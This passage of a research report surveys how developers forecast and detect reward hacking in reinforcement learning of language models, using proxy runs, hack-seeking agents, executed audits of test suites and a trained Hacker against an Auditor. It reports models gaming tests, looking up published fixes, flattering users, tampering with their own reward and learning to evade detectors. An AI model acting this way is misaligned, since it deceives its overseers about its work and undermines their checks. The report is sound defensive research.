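Training changes the policy by reinforcing each rewarded hack. At this rate, the full run would begin with about 0.24 rewarded hacks per step. The line that Lyu and colleagues fitted to their own runs would then put the onset of hacking near step 1,200, with 6,800 steps left. Other settings would change this figure a lot, but hacking could still take over the full run even though the small run was clean.

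Running several seeds helps in two ways. It adds rollouts, which lowers the limit on the hack rate, and it shows whether the first run was just lucky. If a proxy run has a chance $h$ of showing hacking, then $k$ runs all stay clean with probability $(1-h)^k$, which gives a 95% limit on $h$:

| Clean runs | Total rollouts | Upper limit on hack rate | Hacks this allows in 8.2 million rollouts | Upper limit on the chance that another proxy run shows hacking |
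|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,800 | 0.023% | 1,900 | 95% |
| 3 | 38,400 | 0.0078% | 640 | 63% |
| 5 | 64,000 | 0.0047% | 380 | 45% |
| 10 | 128,000 | 0.0023% | 190 | 26% |

Even if ten runs show no hacking, the true rate could still be about one run in four. Adding seeds also doesn't help if hacking is delayed in every run, as it was by the honest phase that Wu and Tang saw with every seed.

One run of 500 steps produces as many rollouts as ten runs of 50 steps and gives a slow hack time to grow. A longer run can show onset at a lower exposure, but adding more short runs doesn't lower that limit. A developer with compute for ten short runs would often do better with two or three longer ones.

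The calculation also assumes that rollouts are independent, but GRPO samples many for each prompt. With 16 rollouts per prompt, 12,800 rollouts cover at most 800 prompts. If the loophole exists on only a few prompts and the policy exploits it every time it gets one of them, the run amounts to 800 observations. The limit then rises to 0.37%, and the full run could contain about 31,000 hacks. Further seeds lower this limit only if they use different prompts.

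### Hacks that nobody recognises

These limits apply only to hacks that someone would notice. If a detector catches half of all hacks, the limit doubles. If the developers have no detector and find no hacks in the 200 rollouts they read out of 12,800, they can rule out only rates above about 1.5%. A rate of 1.5% would produce over 120,000 hacks in the full run.

A simple measure of success, such as the share of games solved, can also hide reward hacking. One fine-tuned Wordle policy solved 64.5% of its games, up from 53%, while exploiting the reward. Its quality score fell because it took longer over many games.

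The policy's reasoning does not always reveal the exploit either. When Beigi and colleagues asked the model directly, it could explain how a hack fooled the tests, but about a third of this understanding did not appear in the reasoning it wrote during training.

Small measurements can also suggest reward hacking where there is none. The Wordle experimenter at first counted one more policy as a hacker because its quality score had fallen by 0.051, but withdrew the claim after two repetitions of the same recipe gave changes of −0.002 and +0.002. The original comparison had tested different policies on different secret words. Developers should use the same prompts before and after training, and repeat any run whose verdict depends on a small change in the quality score.

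### Do order and timing carry over?

Research on ordinary performance gives mixed answers. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* describes how the pass rate $R$ grows with compute $C$ using the curve

$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $A$ the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the compute at which the policy has made half of its total gain, and $B$ the steepness. A recipe can have a low ceiling and still lead early. Take two invented recipes that start at 0.20 with $B = 1$. The first has a ceiling of 0.50 and makes half its gain by 1,000 GPU-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 0.61 and needs 2,500. After 1,000 GPU-hours the first leads by 0.35 to 0.32. After 10,000 it trails by 0.47 to 0.53.

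The real experiments contain such reversals. Runs with small batches looked better at first but then fell behind those with large batches, and runs limited to 14,000 tokens per answer lost their early lead to runs that allowed 32,000. A developer would naturally cut both batch size and the token limit to make a proxy run smaller.

The curve predicts later performance well for stable recipes, but it needs a lot of data. The researchers usually fitted it to the first half of a run, leaving out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because including them made the fits less stable. An entire proxy run may use less compute than that.

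Extrapolating over model size looks more promising. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on maths problems. They measured the share of held-out problems that a model failed, $L$, and fitted

$$\log L = -k(N)\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

where $N$ is the model's size and $k$ is how fast it learns. Larger models learn faster, but the benefit levels off as $k$ approaches $K_{\max}$. Fits to models of up to 32 billion parameters closely predicted how fast the 72-billion model would learn. Here too the early order was misleading, since the 32-billion model led at first when both had used the same compute. This is a good argument for training several small sizes instead of one, at least for predicting accuracy.

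Individual reward curves are harder to predict. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well forecasters could predict 682 training runs from the first 20% of each. On reinforcement learning rewards, the best curve-fitting method had 13% less error than a forecast that repeats the last observed value. Claude Opus 5, which could also read the run's settings, description and code, had 43% less. But using forecasts to choose which reinforcement learning runs in a group to continue worked no better than keeping the current leaders.

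The researchers also tested whether forecasters could tell 100 failing runs from 200 healthy ones. The best language models had an AUC of 0.73 when forecasting 2% of the training budget before the failure, and between 0.61 and 0.67 at 10% before. When the researchers allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the best general monitor caught 41% of the failures.

All of these results concern measured rewards, pass rates or losses, not a separate gold check, so a developer could forecast the training reward perfectly and still not know how much of it came from hacking.

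### Comparing hack rates across model sizes

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured hacking directly at several model sizes. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which read both images and text, to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. A separate model with 235 billion parameters judged which answers were hacks, so any errors it made affect the measured hacking rates.

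To compare training algorithms, the researchers used an extreme reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and subtracted 1 point for anything else. With 2-billion-parameter policies, DAPO, a variant of GRPO with different limits on each update, had a hack rate of 67.2%, about the same as RLOO's. GRPO's rate was much lower, between 48% and 53% across the sizes. At 8 billion parameters, DAPO's rate fell to 45.5%, slightly lower than GRPO's, while RLOO's stayed at 67% to 68%. A developer choosing an algorithm from the small runs would have rejected DAPO for a high hack rate that it no longer had at the larger size.

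The ranking of rewards carried over better. In another experiment, one reward scored only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusing, while a second also checked for keywords from the reference answer. Policies with 2, 4 and 32 billion parameters had hack rates of 42.6%, 33.2% and 18.3% with the first reward, and 25.5%, 16.6% and 11.9% with the second. The small policies' results correctly showed which reward was worse, but overstated how often the largest policy would hack. The experiment compared only two rewards, but developers often want this kind of comparison from a proxy run.

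Hack rates fall with model size in this experiment but rise in Beigi and colleagues' experiment. A likely reason is that the hacks take different amounts of skill. Any of these models can refuse to answer, and the larger ones are better at the honest alternative. Exploiting a test framework is difficult, so the smallest coding model rarely managed it. A developer who wants to extrapolate a hack rate therefore has to know which kind of hack it is, because the rate may rise with model size for one hack and fall for another.

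### Hacks that only a weak policy prefers

Some warnings from a small run are false alarms because the full-size policy can earn the reward honestly. In the SpecBench experiments, Zhao and colleagues found that nearly all the agents passed the visible tests, but agents built on stronger models passed more of the hidden tests, so the gap between the two was smaller. The five models in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* mostly hacked more as the games got harder, and the same problem is harder for a weaker model.

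Developers can identify some warnings that won't carry over to the full run by comparing acceptance rates, since GRPO reinforces a hack only while the hack is accepted more often than the policy's answers are overall. Suppose a judge accepts a certain hack on 60% of problems. Training would reinforce the hack in a small policy that gets 30% of its answers accepted, but discourage it in a full-size policy that already gets 75% accepted. Developers can estimate the larger policy's acceptance rate before the full run by sampling its answers and scoring them.

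This reasoning doesn't rule out a hack that always works, such as a test function that can't fail, because an honest policy still fails some problems and the hack remains attractive on those. A less reliable hack can also remain attractive on the hardest prompts, where the full-size policy may get almost nothing accepted even if its overall average is 75%. Developers also tend to give stronger models harder problems, which lowers the acceptance rate and makes the small run's warning relevant again.

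A small run can overestimate the hack rate at full size and still correctly show that the reward is harmful. Under the reward that favoured refusing, Yao and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model hacked less than half as often as the 2-billion-parameter one, but in 54.9% of comparisons the judge still rated its answers worse than those from before reinforcement learning.

Other false alarms occur when a detector counts mistakes as hacks. EleutherAI's Qwen 3 4B often wrote honest code that failed on unusual inputs. One of the exploitable checkers had too few tests to catch these bugs, so the model seemed good at exploiting it. A larger model that writes correct code would not produce these apparent hacks. Reading a sample of the accepted answers will usually show whether the small model exploited the checker or just wrote buggy code, but the missing tests are a flaw in the reward either way.

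## Other checks before training, and what to do after a warning

Some hacks are too rare to appear in a short proxy run, so a clean result doesn't rule them out. Developers can search for them directly by telling a capable agent to cheat or by submitting wrong answers to the reward source. These searches can show that a loophole exists, but not whether a policy in training would find it.

### Agents that look for exploits

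Xiaomi screened its training environments this way for the models in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the larger of which has 1.02 trillion parameters. In one common type of task, the model had to fix a bug in an open-source project, and the project's tests determined the reward. A recurring hack was to look up the published fix. In one rollout, the model was supposed to fix a bug in pytest, a Python testing tool, and it installed a newer release to read the corrected code.

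The researchers first removed whatever could leak a solution, such as build logs and later versions of the code, and restricted network access. They then had a "hack agent" search each environment for exploits, starting from examples of hacks they had seen in early experiments. It found many exploits that had never appeared in training and that the cleanup had missed. The researchers fixed these and ran the agent again, which exposed further weaknesses. The share of hackable environments fell over successive rounds, and they stopped when the agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment.

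Xiaomi still audited rollouts throughout the final run, because a policy changes during training and may discover shortcuts that the hack agent missed. The larger model became more capable during that run, and its score on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. It also had many chances to find shortcuts, since each training step used about 25,000 rollouts.

Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout the run, which still allows up to about 500 per step. It is unclear how much of the low rate came from the screening, because Xiaomi also set the reward of confirmed hacks to zero, which would have kept them from spreading even in a leaky environment. The grader used to confirm hacks looked for evidence that a rollout had relied on an external or leaked answer, so the 2% may not include code that passed only because the tests were incomplete.

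### Wrong patches checked by execution

An attacker's claim to have found an exploit also needs checking. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, attacked 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports that come with the project's own fix and tests. The procedure had four steps:

1. A language model reads the bug report, the tests and the start of the reference fix. It writes up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem.
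2. Rajan runs the patches that the model is confident about against the tests.
3. Rajan compares each passing patch with the reference fix and discards copies.
4. A second model writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan runs the script on the patch and on the reference fix, and counts the task as hackable if any result differs.

The last two steps changed the result. Claude Sonnet 4 passed the tests on 14 tasks, but on three of them its only passing patches were the reference fix itself. The first version of the paper, from June 2026, had counted all 14 and reported a rate of 28.6%. The corrected rate is 22.4%, and a newer attacker raised it again:

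| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable tasks, counting only inputs described in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing the reference fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is stricter because it excludes patches that differ from the reference on some other input, though these may be valid alternatives. The bottom row is closest to training, where the policy doesn't see the reference fix. In that condition, 31% of the patches that passed the tests matched the reference, probably because the shortest patch that passes is often the correct one.

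These rates depend heavily on the attacker, which supports Xiaomi's decision to keep auditing. On the same tests, the rate was more than twice as high when the newer model was the attacker. Repeating the attack also found more hackable tasks. Three runs with Sonnet 5.5 found 28 or 29 each, and 35 in total.

An attack can also miss tests that accept ordinary mistakes. On DeepSWE, Rajan's attacks found hacks on 9 of 112 tasks. Rajan then checked 1,344 passing patches that five leading models had written for 103 tasks not already repaired or excluded. Model reviewers confirmed that 12 of the patches, across 8 tasks, were wrong. The models had written these patches in normal attempts at the benchmark, without being told to cheat.

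On scientific tasks, an agent told to attack the graders also missed flaws. It failed on all 61 tasks that it finished. Rajan then mechanically corrupted the reference answers, for example by scaling or shuffling the values, and 5 of 40 graders accepted clearly wrong answers. The agent had attacked four of these five graders without success. One of the five gave full reward when the key values in a table were not numbers. A policy could produce such an answer by accident, and training would reinforce it.

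Executed audits are cheap. The three Sonnet 5.5 attacks and the checks on their patches cost $14.36 in model calls, or about $0.29 per task. At that rate, auditing 10,000 tasks would cost about $2,900, plus the computing needed to run the tests. By comparison, Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model.

It is less clear how much harm the loopholes do in training. Rajan makes no claim about this and cites a preregistered GRPO experiment on basic Python problems, in which leaky tests changed scores on held-out problems by only 0.2 points. Like any static test, an audit also does not measure how likely the policy is to write such patches.

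### Training a policy to attack the reward model

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained a policy specifically to exploit a learned reward model. (The team includes the three researchers who studied evaluator modelling in coding models.) The policy, called the Hacker, competes with a small classifier called the Auditor. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability $A$ that an answer is genuine. The Hacker's reward is

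$$R + \lambda \log A$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score and $\lambda$ is 0.5 by default. There is also a KL penalty. An answer that the Auditor considers 90% likely to be genuine loses only 0.05, while one it considers 10% likely to be genuine loses 1.15. The researchers keep retraining the Auditor on the Hacker's latest answers, so the Hacker has to find hacks that look increasingly genuine.

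This method produces a detector for the full run, while an ordinary proxy run produces a warning and trains a policy that has no reason to avoid detection. The researchers freeze the Auditor and train a new policy on the reward $R \cdot A^{\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ set to 2 or 3. At $\gamma = 2$, an answer with $A = 0.9$ keeps 81% of its reward, and one with $A = 0.2$ keeps 4%. The Hacker is as large as the new policy, since both start from the same model of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Training took about 72 hours on eight Nvidia A40 chips.

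For Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | PPO | PPO with stronger regularisation (KL) | PPO with a reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | PPO with the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's disagreement) | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.1 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Gaming of coding tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
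| Success on held-out coding tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 34.8% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The Auditor removed nearly all of the increase in sycophancy, but the policy still gamed coding tests almost five times as often as before reinforcement learning. Beigi and colleagues argue that the Auditor worked better than retraining the reward model because retraining is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around. That explanation is unconvincing because the Auditor is also frozen while the new policy trains, so the policy might get around it too in a longer run.

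Pressure to evade the Auditor seemed to make the Hacker more useful. When the researchers lowered $\lambda$ to 0.1, the final policy gamed tests in 29.6% of cases instead of 18.4%. They didn't report results for $\lambda = 0$, the setting closest to an ordinary proxy run with a detector trained alongside it.

The method needs access to a learned reward model's activations, so it doesn't apply directly to a test suite. Auditors trained on either sycophancy or excessive length detected the other fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77, but transfer to or from test gaming gave AUCs of only 0.55 to 0.62. A developer therefore can't rely on an Auditor to detect a kind of hack that its Hacker never tried.

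### Choosing between the checks

| Check | Finds | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy run | Hacks that a policy learns without instructions, including accidental ones | Rare or slow hacks, and hacks beyond a small policy's ability | About 13 GPU-hours per run for Deng and colleagues' 0.6-billion-parameter model |
| Exploit-seeking agent | Deliberate exploits too rare for a short run | Accidental hacks, and whether training would reinforce an exploit | Model calls and repeated repairs |
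| Executed audit | Tests that accept wrong patches | Flaws the attacker doesn't try, and the policy's propensity | About $0.29 per task in model calls |
| Trained Hacker | Hacks that evade a detector | Kinds of hack outside its training | About 576 GPU-hours on A40 chips |

For coding tasks, it makes sense to run the audit before the proxy run. The audit takes little compute and can remove obvious loopholes that would otherwise dominate the proxy run. The proxy run can then show whether a policy learns to exploit anything the attacker missed.

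### Repairing the reward source

The most direct response to a warning is to repair the reward source and repeat the proxy run. But a repair that adds a faulty test can make a task impossible to solve honestly, which leaves any remaining hack as the only way to earn reward. In Rajan's results, 61.9% of the repair tests that were written by a language model and gave a clear result failed on the reference fix. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists environments that are impossible to solve without cheating among the causes that contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour.

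Asking another model to approve the repairs didn't solve the problem. In one trial, the judge model reported that 7 of 8 hackable tasks were fixed, but running the tests confirmed only one fix. A repair test should pass on the reference fix and fail on the known hack, and developers can check both by running it. Rajan later produced tests that met both conditions for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the training data of an open coding agent.

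Even a correct repair covers only the loopholes developers know about. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first hack, another soon replaced it. Learned reward models are also hard to repair completely. In the Llama-3.1-8B results, the policy still gamed nearly a third of coding tests after the researchers retrained the reward model on known hacks. Developers therefore have to plan for several rounds of repair and testing.

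### Changing the recipe or stopping early

If developers can't repair the reward source, they can change the training recipe, for example by lowering the learning rate or strengthening the KL penalty. These changes leave the loophole in place, so they may only delay hacking, and they can also slow learning of the intended task. For Llama-3.1-8B, the KL penalty reduced test gaming by 13 percentage points but also eliminated about two fifths of PPO's improvement on held-out coding tests. Deng and colleagues chose prompt orders that delayed hacking without lowering accuracy, but the loophole remained.

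If the forecast is right, stopping the full run before the forecast onset avoids the worst of the hacking, but the policy also misses anything it would have learned afterwards. If onset is defined as the point where half of the rollouts are hacks, a policy stopped shortly before it may already be hacking very often.

Developers can instead save regular checkpoints and return to an earlier one when they find hacking. Anthropic did this in February 2026, discarding three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it padded its answers with disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic changed the environments and resumed training from a checkpoint saved before the behaviour began.

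This approach depends on noticing the hacking soon enough. But it has an advantage over repairing the reward and continuing from the latest checkpoint. Beigi, Jin and Huang found that a policy that has hacked before can relearn to hack much faster if a loophole remains.

### Adding a gold check

Developers can also apply a gold check to a sample of rollouts during the full run. If 2% of rollouts are hacks, checking about 150 random ones gives a 95% chance of including at least one. If 0.1% are hacks, the same chance requires checking about 3,000. An expert could plausibly read 150 rollouts once, but not at every step of a long run.

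Automated checks scale better, though they use a lot of compute. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored. Xiaomi's grader accounted for 12.7% of the cost of reinforcement learning on its larger model, or about $330,000, but that includes ranking solutions by quality.

Reviewers may also disagree about what they find. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes an agent that tried to read the answers to a programming contest when none were available. METR counted this as reward hacking but was unsure whether it was cheating. At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

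If developers use a check to penalise a policy during training, the policy can learn to hide the behaviour instead of giving it up. Anthropic says it modified a classifier in its training environments to avoid encouraging the model to evade the classifier. Xiaomi penalised confirmed hacks, so its low hack rate would be more convincing if a second check that didn't affect the reward also found few hacks.

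### What laboratories say about small trial runs

OpenAI has come closest to describing a proxy run. In August 2026, it said that it was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it conducted "smaller-scale training and evaluations" to assess the model's behaviour, validate safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. The company didn't say how small these runs were, whether they used the planned run's rewards or whether it was looking for reward hacking in particular.

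In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases, stronger requirements for evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before external release. These requirements are broader than a test for loopholes in a reward source.

Anthropic describes automated reviews of all environments before and during training, but doesn't mention small trial runs as a way to detect hacking. In April 2026, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of those in use for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It reinstated flagged environments only after fixing them.

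Anthropic also trained a model on 80 environments chosen because earlier runs or reviews had revealed loopholes in them. The experiment tested how reward hacking affects a model's wider behaviour and was not meant to find unknown loopholes. In simulations, the model tampered with its own reward function and attacked other systems to succeed at its tasks.

Hacks from early experiments helped Xiaomi find loopholes by guiding its hack agent, but *MiMo-V2.6* doesn't present those experiments as forecasts of the final run. So none of these companies' accounts describes using small runs to predict reward hacking in a planned larger run, although the companies may do this without publishing the details.
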